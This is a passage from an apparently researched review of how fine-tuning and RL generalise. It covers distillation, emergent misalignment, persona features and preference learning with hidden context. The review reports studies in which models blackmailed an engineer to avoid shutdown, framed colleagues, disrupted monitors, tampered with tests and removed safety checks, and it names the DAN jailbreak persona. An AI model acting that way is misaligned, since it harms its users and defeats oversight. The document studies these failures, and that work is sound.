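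An independent test on a smaller model gave a much worse result at first. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, distilled maths, code and instruction-following specialists into a student based on SmolLM3-3B. The table shows, for both studies, the share of the specialists' gain that each combined model kept. Ma and colleagues calculate a share for each domain and average them, while Gao and colleagues calculate one share from the average score, so small differences between the columns mean little.

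| Method | Ma and colleagues (30B) | Gao and colleagues (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL | 88% | 49% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% | 33% |
| Adding their weight changes (task arithmetic) | 86% | 72% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 94% | 36% |
| Corrected multi-teacher distillation | – | 83% |

Averaging the weights of three specialists leaves only a third of each one's change, so a low score is unsurprising.

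Gao and colleagues first checked whether the three specialists gave the student conflicting training signals. They compared the highest and lowest probabilities the specialists assigned to each token. The ratio between them averaged only about 1.13 and exceeded 2.7 on just 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement from training lowered the final score.

The main fault was how the training averaged its loss. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of all prompts, but their responses averaged about 409 tokens, compared with roughly 10,500 for maths and code. Because the loss was averaged over all tokens, instruction following supplied only 0.99% of the training signal by token count. The multi-task model's final instruction-following score was 6.2 points lower than that of a student distilled from the instruction-following specialist alone.

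Gao and colleagues made three corrections:

- **Equal token shares.** They weighted the loss so that each domain contributed a third of it. Each instruction-following token received a weight of about 33, and each maths or code token about 0.7.
- **More weight for larger gaps.** As the student approached one specialist, they moved weight towards domains where it was further behind. The opposite rule, which boosted domains with small remaining gaps, made training collapse.
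- **Up-to-date advantages.** The training made several updates from each batch of responses, so they recalculated the student's probabilities before each one.

Equalising the token shares alone added 1.17 points to the average score, almost all of it from instruction following. With all three corrections, the student kept 83% of the specialists' gain.

How the loss is averaged may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. Ma and colleagues' published formula divides each response's loss by its length, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Instruction following also made up a larger share of their prompts, at 35%, and their model was ten times as large. So Gao and colleagues' first result is a warning about a particular implementation more than about distillation from several teachers.

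### Can joint training beat the specialists?

A student that only imitates its specialists has little reason to surpass them, which is a drawback when the student is the stronger model. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model on four kinds of puzzle, for which they had specialists with 4 billion parameters. They kept the ordinary reward from an automatic check and used the specialists only to adjust the size of each update:

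g̃ = g + λ⟨d, g⟩d

Here g is the student's own gradient for a token, d is a unit vector in the direction that RL had shifted the specialist's preferences at that point, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment strengthens the part of g that lies along d, in whichever direction the check supports. If g is zero, g̃ is also zero, so the specialist can speed up learning but can't add a separate goal.

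The student outperformed all four specialists. Mixed RL without teachers also matched the specialists, but Park and colleagues' method needed 55% fewer updates to reach that level. A jointly trained model therefore doesn't have to perform worse than the specialists. But the student was twice their size, so it's unclear how much of its advantage came from joint training and how much from the larger model.

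Comparisons between multi-task models and specialists of the same size give mixed results. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with RL on four tasks in sequence, and it beat their specialists by about one point on average at both sizes, but each specialist had trained on only one task. Ding and colleagues' mixed model scored below the specialists on maths, code and question answering, and slightly above them on creative writing. A fair test would give the joint model and the specialists the same size and starting point, and the same amount of training on each task.

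## When does training one narrow behaviour change conduct elsewhere?

The transfer discussed so far involves skills, such as solving maths problems or searching an online shop, but fine-tuning can also change how a model treats people. In 2025, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code would praise Nazi ideology or suggest a contract killing in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful conduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour. The first experiments used SFT, but RL can produce the same effect, and good conduct can also spread.

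### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response containing code with a security flaw and no comment. The requests never mentioned security. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the response also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests.

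The researchers then asked the model eight open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o also scored each answer for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Three control experiments help to identify the cause.

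- **Secure code.** Models trained in a very similar way on code without flaws did not become broadly misaligned.
- **Jailbreak training.** Models trained to accept harmful requests did accept them, but they didn't volunteer harmful advice to ordinary users. The insecure-code models typically still refused harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training.
- **Requested flaws.** Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it (for a class, say), did not become broadly misaligned either.

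The flawed code therefore doesn't cause the effect by itself. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the responses imply, since slipping a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program looks malicious and supplying one for a lesson doesn't.

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training data contain no advice or code. The same group had GPT-4o continue sequences of numbers under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned models on the sequences. The data often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test question had the same format as the training prompts.

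### How common is the effect?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice. They generated questions on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, at higher rates than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

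Safety training doesn't explain the effect. Wang and colleagues found the effect at similar rates in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been pretrained, but that model's answers are hard to classify because they were all in code. For example, it might write a line that displays "join my cult" on a web page, which is both a security flaw and a misaligned answer.

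Open models show the effect less consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, replicated it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of their 12 open models showed it reliably across random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. Misalignment emerged after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so they recommend stopping training earlier. Betley and colleagues also saw the coding habit develop first in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it was still strengthening when misalignment began to rise after about 40 steps. They doubt that stopping early is enough. How much task performance a developer loses by stopping early probably depends on the model and the data.

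In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 open models and 13 training sets for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. They add that the usual rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds.

Most of these experiments train on responses written by language models. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, including flawed ones. Fewer than 1% of the fine-tuned models' responses were misaligned, excluding models that had become too incoherent. Ordinary human error in training data may therefore be less dangerous than the experiments with synthetic data suggest.

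### Rewarding bad answers

SFT on bad advice gives the model thousands of complete responses to imitate, which may contain many hints of malice as well as mistakes. RL gives it only a score, so Wang and colleagues used RL to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, in separate runs on code, health, law and car maintenance. For comparison, they repeated the training with a grader that rewarded accurate answers.

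Misalignment increased as the models learned to give bad answers. Later checkpoints also became less coherent, so the researchers tested the last one that stayed within preset limits on incoherence. Many runs produced significant misalignment on unrelated questions. Rewarding wrong answers in one domain was enough to cause this, which suggests that the broad behaviour was already easy for the model to produce.

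Under RL, the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini trained without safety data, although safety training had made little difference under SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in on-policy training. This is plausible because RL can reinforce only responses the model has sampled, and a model without safety training presumably samples malicious ones more often.

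o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and after training on bad answers, that reasoning sometimes mentioned another character. One model referred to a "bad boy persona", and others to "AntiGPT" or to DAN, a character that users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. Models rewarded for accurate answers mentioned such characters much less often.

### Finding the persona features

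Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has a direction d in the space of the model's activity. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. The search had four steps.

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and measured how much each feature's average activity had changed.
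2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They changed the activity h at each token to h + αd, where α sets the strength. A positive α should make the original model misaligned, and a negative α should make a misaligned model behave better. They limited α so that no more than 10% of responses became incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated the most influential features to work out what each one represented.

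Ten features passed the test in both directions. The most influential, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

The third step, called steering, tests whether a feature causes a behaviour or is only correlated with it. A feature might become more active simply because the model is writing nasty text, but if subtracting the feature stops the nasty text, then the feature helps to produce it. The toxic persona feature also perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined, but they had selected it from a huge set of features using many of the same models and prompts, which makes the result less impressive.

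Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found similar features when they studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's responses misaligned, and steering it the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

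A persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, Wang and colleagues' models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active.

### When models learn to cheat

Many RL runs accidentally reward cheating, whereas few developers would deliberately reward bad advice. In one of OpenAI's runs, a model in the o3-mini family learned to tamper with the tests on programming problems, and by the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared it with a copy that was trained under a stricter grader and hardly ever tried to cheat. They also compared copies of GPT-4o trained by SFT on examples of cheating with copies trained on examples of honest work.

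All four models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But both cheating models were more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The GPT-4o version also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. Learning to cheat had led to other forms of dishonesty and corner-cutting, but not to open malice. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which Betley and colleagues cite, found a broader effect, with models trained to cheat on harmless tasks becoming misaligned.

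For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They used RL on contest programming problems that a model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The models learned about the cheats either from a system prompt that described them and told the model not to use them, or from earlier training on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them.

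Six tests measured misalignment afterwards. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses in some of the runs in which the model learned to cheat. The "Open questions" come from Betley and colleagues.

| Model and source of the cheats | Average of six tests | Open questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
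| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first seed | 12.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second seed | 10.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first seed | 6.3 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second seed | 5.7 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The averages make the change look broader than the individual tests do. In the run with the highest average, about 84% of the total came from Frame Colleague. The rest came from the open questions, Monitor Disruption and a set of questions about alignment. Going by the published numbers, the other two tests were at or near zero. Chance also affected the results, since the two Olmo 7B runs with documents differed only in their random seed but were 26 points apart on Frame Colleague.

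Golechha and colleagues also ran the same RL with the cheats disabled, which separates the effect of cheating from that of RL itself. Most models that learned about the cheats from the prompt became more misaligned than this baseline on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed. When models learned about the cheats from documents instead, the increase was clear for Olmo 32B and less certain for Olmo 7B, whose baseline had also drifted towards misalignment. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from documents alone. In a misconfigured run that combined documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned.

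The documents themselves made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any RL, so the final scores in that setting don't measure the effect of cheating alone. Learning to cheat can worsen a model's conduct elsewhere, but the damage ranges from none to severe, and a developer who tested with only the open questions would miss most of it.

### Good conduct can spread too

Narrow training can also repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 small training steps on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, although the new data did not involve code. Retraining on secure code instead lowered the score to 0.1%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health data had suppressed the broader misalignment more than the tendency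 to write insecure code.

RL that rewards good conduct in one domain can improve conduct in others, in a model that nobody has deliberately damaged. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a run that rewarded beneficial traits only in conversations about health. The model scored 98.3% on questions about alignment, 4.3 percentage points higher than a baseline given the same compute. It also did better on a misalignment test, scoring 87.7% against 84.0%, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A second run left out all health and science conversations and still improved results on health tests. These gains are modest, partly because the baseline was already close to the maximum.

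SFT gives a similar result. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a model trained without safety data was then fine-tuned on examples that followed a written set of principles. Its safety improved even on categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data. However, the significance tests treat the five responses to each prompt as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty.

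### Do reasons generalise further than examples?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to stop Claude models working as agents from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional scenarios, called honeypots, which gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different data, with these approximate results.

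| Training data | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with Claude behaving well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with Claude also explaining its values | 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding explanations helped much more. Conversations in which Claude only advised a user who faced the dilemma still worked as well as the largest honeypot set, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

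These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the explanations. The researchers produced the explanations by adding instructions about ethics while generating the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The instructions could have changed the quality of the decisions as well as the explanations. For the advice data, the crucial step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and a rewrite can improve many things at once.

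A smaller experiment by Anthropic separates the effect of reasons from that of examples more cleanly. Two models first learned different specifications of the values behind a set of cheese preferences, then learned from identical examples of those preferences. Each model extended its own values to new subjects such as art and transport. Because the examples were identical, the difference must have come from the earlier teaching. Cheese preferences are very different from blackmail, but the result supports the claim that teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour can shape how it generalises.

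Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through synthetic documents, along with stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later RL on harmlessness. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat tasks in RL made behaviour on honeypot tests improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

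Good results on one test don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in RL tasks that reward cheating.

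### Does the model adopt a different character?

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, and those characters also behave badly in other ways. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes a general version, the persona selection model, in which later training works like evidence about which character the assistant is.

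As an invented example, suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is helpful rather than malicious. A helpful assistant leaves a hidden security flaw in 5% of its code, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed response then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the odds are even after three responses and 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice after six. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it equally often and the odds would not change. This matches the control experiment with requested flaws. The same reasoning may explain why inoculation prompting, which means telling the model to produce the bad behaviour during training, can reduce its spread.

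The steering experiments and the characters named in o3-mini's reasoning support this account, but the data don't fit a complete switch of character. The example predicts near-certain malice after 6,000 flawed responses, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A deceptive character might also claim to be aligned, so this doesn't refute the account, but it counts against one consistent persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data also makes the model worse at keeping different characters distinct.

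A rival explanation is that the broad solution is simpler than the narrow one. Suppose training adds a vector v to the model's internal activity, shifting it towards harmful answers. The broad solution adds v on every prompt. The narrow one adds g(x) · v, where g(x) is 1 for coding requests and 0 for everything else. If the training data contain only coding requests, both solutions fit equally well, so the model can fit the data without learning to compute g.

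In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution, one that learns the trained behaviour without changing conduct elsewhere. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well as the others and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but it doesn't prove that no narrow one exists. The broad solution's simplicity also doesn't explain why training on code with hidden flaws leads to malice while training on code with requested flaws doesn't, since both datasets contain only coding requests.

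The test questions may also resemble the training data more than they seem to. One of the eight open questions asks how to make a quick buck. As *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out, this is not a new domain for a model trained on risky financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts in the original model's internal activity, and found that more distant prompts were less likely to draw a misaligned answer after training. Zhang and colleagues could likewise predict alignment scores from the model's activity on the test prompts before the narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that code-like formats increase misalignment, which is also consistent with an effect of resemblance to the training data.

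A prompt's similarity to the training prompts seems to be a good guide to whether a trained behaviour will appear, but it doesn't determine what the behaviour is. The secure and insecure code used for training answered the same kind of coding requests, so the test questions were about equally similar to both sets of prompts, yet only the insecure code made the model malicious. The explanation must involve the content of the responses, such as the character they imply.

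## Can one set of weights hold several stances, and how is it trained to?

Training data from a single context don't show where a behaviour should stop. A developer who wants one model to be both a blunt code reviewer and a gentle programming tutor can therefore train it in both contexts and reward different behaviour in each. This is enough in principle for the model to learn both stances, but the context is often missing from some part of the training. Developers have tried putting it in the prompt, the weights, and separate systems around the model.

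### Why two stances need not conflict

Let c be the context, such as the tutor's system prompt, and let r_c be the reward that suits it. The ideal policy has a separate solution for every prompt, so including c in the prompt gives it a separate solution for every context too:

π*(y|c,x) = π0(y|c,x) · exp(r_c(x,y)/β) / Z(c,x)

The reviewer's reward doesn't appear in the tutor's solution, so making the reviewer blunter costs the tutor nothing.

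This argument can fail in two ways. If the input doesn't contain c, both applications get the same distribution of responses, however large the network is. Even when c is present, behaviour may leak from one application to the other because they share parameters.

### When nobody records the context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which it defines as anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no information about income, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less to everyone, including the students who need it.

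The same thing can happen with the reviewer and the tutor. Suppose the model can give either a blunt or a gentle reply, and starts out equally likely to give each. The reviewer's application supplies 70% of the comparisons, and its raters prefer the blunt reply 95% of the time. The tutor's application supplies the other 30%, and its raters prefer the gentle reply 95% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) If nobody labels the comparisons by application, the pooled preference for blunt replies is

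0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the blunt reply then scores log(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75 points higher. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy favours bluntness by exp(0.75/0.5) ≈ 4.5 to 1, so it is blunt about 82% of the time in both applications. With labels, the gap is log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 points, in opposite directions for the two applications, so the policy is blunt 99.7% of the time as a reviewer and 0.3% of the time as a tutor.

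Without labels, RL exaggerates the majority's preference rather than producing a compromise. With β = 0.1, the policy would be blunt more than 99.9% of the time in both applications, even though 30% of the comparisons came from raters who nearly always preferred gentleness.

The label also has to reach both the reward model and the policy. The table shows how often the ideal policy is blunt when β = 0.5 and 70% of the RL prompts also come from the reviewer's application.

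| Which part receives the label | Blunt as reviewer | Blunt as tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82% | 82% |
| Policy only | 82% | 82% |
| Reward model only | 91% | 91% |
| Both | 99.7% | 0.3% |

If only the policy receives the label, the reward is the same in both contexts, so RL raises the odds of bluntness by the same factor in each. A company could therefore train with different system prompts and still get a single stance, because its reward model never received those prompts. If only the reward model receives the label, the policy must use one distribution for everyone. The best it can do is follow the average reward, which favours bluntness by 0.7 × 2.94 − 0.3 × 2.94 ≈ 1.18 points.

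### Which preference wins?

With more than two kinds of reply, the majority doesn't always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on unlabelled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. For n possible replies, the Borda count of reply a is

B(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a,b)

where p(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and comparing a reply with itself counts as one half. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between uniformly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

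Suppose the comparisons also include rambling and evasive replies. The reviewer's raters, still 70% of all raters, always rank the replies as blunt, gentle, rambling, evasive. The tutor's raters always rank them as gentle, rambling, evasive, blunt. The blunt reply beats the gentle one in 70% of their direct comparisons, but the gentle reply has the higher Borda count, 0.70 to 0.65, because it always beats both bad replies, while the tutor's raters put the blunt one last. Without the bad replies, the blunt reply would win by 0.60 to 0.40. So the stance both applications get can depend on which poor replies a company happened to include in its comparisons.

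Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply from such data, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. The Pell Grant information helps low-income students a great deal and only slightly inconveniences the others, but the comparisons don't show that difference. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. For example, raters who want gentle replies could rank blunt ones last even if they prefer them to evasive ones.

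### Hidden context in a real dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. When developers combine the two halves without labelling which is which, the rater's instructions become hidden context.

The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the combined data. They then gave the models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

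| Comparisons used for training | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unlabelled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, unlabelled, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of cases, probably because a harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt often looks more helpful than a refusal. These figures measure how the reward models ranked ready-made replies, so a chatbot trained with those reward models might behave somewhat differently.

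The last row comes from distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single number. In its simplest version, reply a has a mean score μ_a and a spread σ_a, and the model predicts that people prefer a to b with probability

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the reply. For the cautious scoring in the table, the researchers used a more flexible version of the method and took the score at the bottom 1% of each range. This penalises replies that look good by one standard and bad by another.

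Developers can also use the method to detect that a label is missing. The share of variation in the scores explained by the replies, r², was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. However, cautious scoring makes a single policy more careful in every context. It doesn't restore separate stances, so a security researcher and a schoolchild would still be treated the same.

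When the label is missing, a model may be able to infer it. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) uses a small set D of preference pairs from one user or group. A second network, h, turns D into a list of multipliers, which scale the model's parameters θ element by element to give θ′ = θ ⊙ h(D). A school could then supply a few examples of replies it prefers instead of describing its stance in words. The method still depends on knowing which preference pairs came from the same source.

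### Can a network keep contexts apart?

One model can learn two opposite policies. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) used SFT to make a model's behaviour depend on the language it reasoned in. SFT trained it to answer one set of questions correctly and refuse another when reasoning in English, and to refuse the first set when reasoning in Chinese. Afterwards, the model still reasoned in both languages and had learned the intended behaviour for each.

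The researchers then applied GRPO only to the questions that the English policy refused, with a reward that did not depend on the reasoning language. Scores on those questions improved, but scores on the other set collapsed because the Chinese policy refuses the questions in that set. RL had apparently switched the model to the Chinese policy, including the behaviour that the reward had not targeted.

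The researchers built this model to demonstrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary training. The model could earn more reward by switching policies because the prompt didn't determine which one to use. This suggests using a system prompt to identify the application and rewarding the right stance under each prompt, so that switching to the wrong stance loses reward.

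To teach one model separate stances, the reward has to change with the system prompt, preferably on the same requests. A model that gets the same faulty function under the reviewer's and the tutor's prompts can't tell from the function which manner to adopt. If the prompts vary but the reward stays the same, the model can do well by ignoring the prompt, which is useful for behaviour that should hold everywhere. This fits Anthropic's finding that varied system prompts in RL helped good conduct carry over to honeypot tests.

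### RL under several system prompts

The most direct way to train several stances needs no change to the model's architecture. One round of training could work as follows.

1. Choose an application and put its system prompt before a user's request.
2. Sample a group of responses from the current policy under that prompt.
3. Score them with that application's reward, for example by giving a judge model the school's rules for tutoring.
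4. Calculate the advantages within that group and update the shared parameters.

The developer then repeats this with the other applications. The method requires one training run and one stored model, but every application needs its own reward and training samples. At deployment, the system prompt also takes up part of the input in every conversation.

Keeping the groups separate matters because different applications may score responses on different scales. Suppose two reviewer responses earn 0.9 and 0.7, and two tutor responses earn 0.5 and 0.3 from a harsher judge. In separate groups, the better response of each pair gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1. In a single group, the tutor responses get advantages of −0.45 and −1.34, so training discourages even the better one.

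*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by RL under six system prompts, which differed only in a role number, such as "You are role 1". The aim was to make the roles give different answers to the same question. Leaving out penalties for excess length and bad formatting, the reward for response i was

r_i = λ_q · q_i + λ_d · g_i · d_i

The term q_i measures the response's quality. The gate g_i is 1 if the response passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on how well the starting model answered the same prompt. The distance d_i measures how much the response differs in meaning from the most similar response by another role. λ_q and λ_d weight the quality and distance terms. Here all six roles belong in one group because the reward depends on comparing them.

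On new open-ended prompts, a measure of how much the answers differed rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Adding the role numbers without training raised it only to 0.145, so training produced most of the increase. The trained model named 40 distinct shades of blue in 100 responses, compared with 18 for the starting model. But when the task was to propose future scientific papers, the measure rose only from 0.155 to 0.176.

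This method rewards the roles only for differing, so it doesn't assign a stance to any of them. A developer who wanted a reviewer and a tutor to behave in particular ways would replace d_i with a score for how well the response fits the application. Still, some of the less successful versions show how completely a system prompt can separate two kinds of behaviour. The table gives average scores on seven tests of general ability, such as maths and reading comprehension.

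| Reward used in training | Score without a role | Score with a role |
|---|---|---|
| *No training* | *62.9%* | *56.6%* |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Quality plus diversity, no gate, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| Quality plus diversity, no gate, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% |

When diversity was the only reward, the model became almost useless if its system prompt contained a role number, but without one it scored nearly as well as before training. Although the learned behaviour was undesirable, it shows that the network could keep two contexts apart based on a single line of text.

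The complete method, with its quality gate, separated the roles and the default persona less cleanly. *Forty Shades of Blue* claims that leaving out the role number recovers the starting model's standard behaviour. But although all the RL training used roles, the average score without a role rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, and the score on a truthfulness test rose from 22.2% to 57.9%. The starting model scored 64.9% on that test when it could write out its reasoning first, so training may have taught it to use knowledge it already had, or simply to answer in a readable form. Either way, training with role prompts also changed the default persona, in this case for the better.

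Training took a moderate amount of compute. Two passes through 10,000 prompts took about 24 hours on four Nvidia H200 processors, and the main model was trained for four passes.

### Blending trained models

Developers can also set the stance through the weights. In 2023, Rame, Couairon and colleagues, in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one specialist per reward from the same starting model, then averaging their weights. For two rewards, the combined model is

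θ_λ = λ · θ₁ + (1 − λ) · θ₂

where λ runs from 0 to 1. For example, θ₁ could come from training on completeness and θ₂ from training on factual accuracy. Changing λ gives a new balance without further training. The older approach was to choose a weighted sum of the rewards and run RL on it, with a new run for every balance.

Averaging the weights of two networks needn't produce a working network. Rame and colleagues' method depends on the average doing at least as well on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores:

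R_k(θ_λ) ≥ λ · R_k(θ₁) + (1 − λ) · R_k(θ₂)

They found that this held across their tests, which they attribute to the shared pretrained starting point keeping the specialists' weights close together. In summarisation tests with LLaMA-7b, blending gave a range of balances between rewards about as good as separate RL runs did. The gap to the ideal was 0.367 for blending and 0.340 for separate runs on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts. The method needs one training run per reward, and the blended model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

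Blending can fail when the best compromise is a reply that neither specialist would give. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible outputs. The version here uses the paper's rewards with invented labels.

| Reply | Reviewer's reward | Tutor's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gentle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plain but kind | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

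Without a KL penalty, one specialist always gives the blunt reply and the other always gives the gentle one. Mixing their output probabilities can't produce the third reply, even though it is the best choice at equal weights. Averaging the specialists' weights also failed when the researchers tested this case.

With a KL penalty, blending can work much better. Multiplying the probabilities of two ideal policies, π_λ ∝ π₁^λ · π₂^(1−λ), combines them exactly, because their rewards then add in the exponent. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives each reply equal probability, each specialist gives the third reply only about 8% of the time, but the equal blend gives it 86% of the time. The specialists need to keep some probability on replies that suit both applications, and long training without a penalty can remove it. Averaging weights only approximates multiplying probabilities, so it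 may lose some of the benefit.

### Training on every balance

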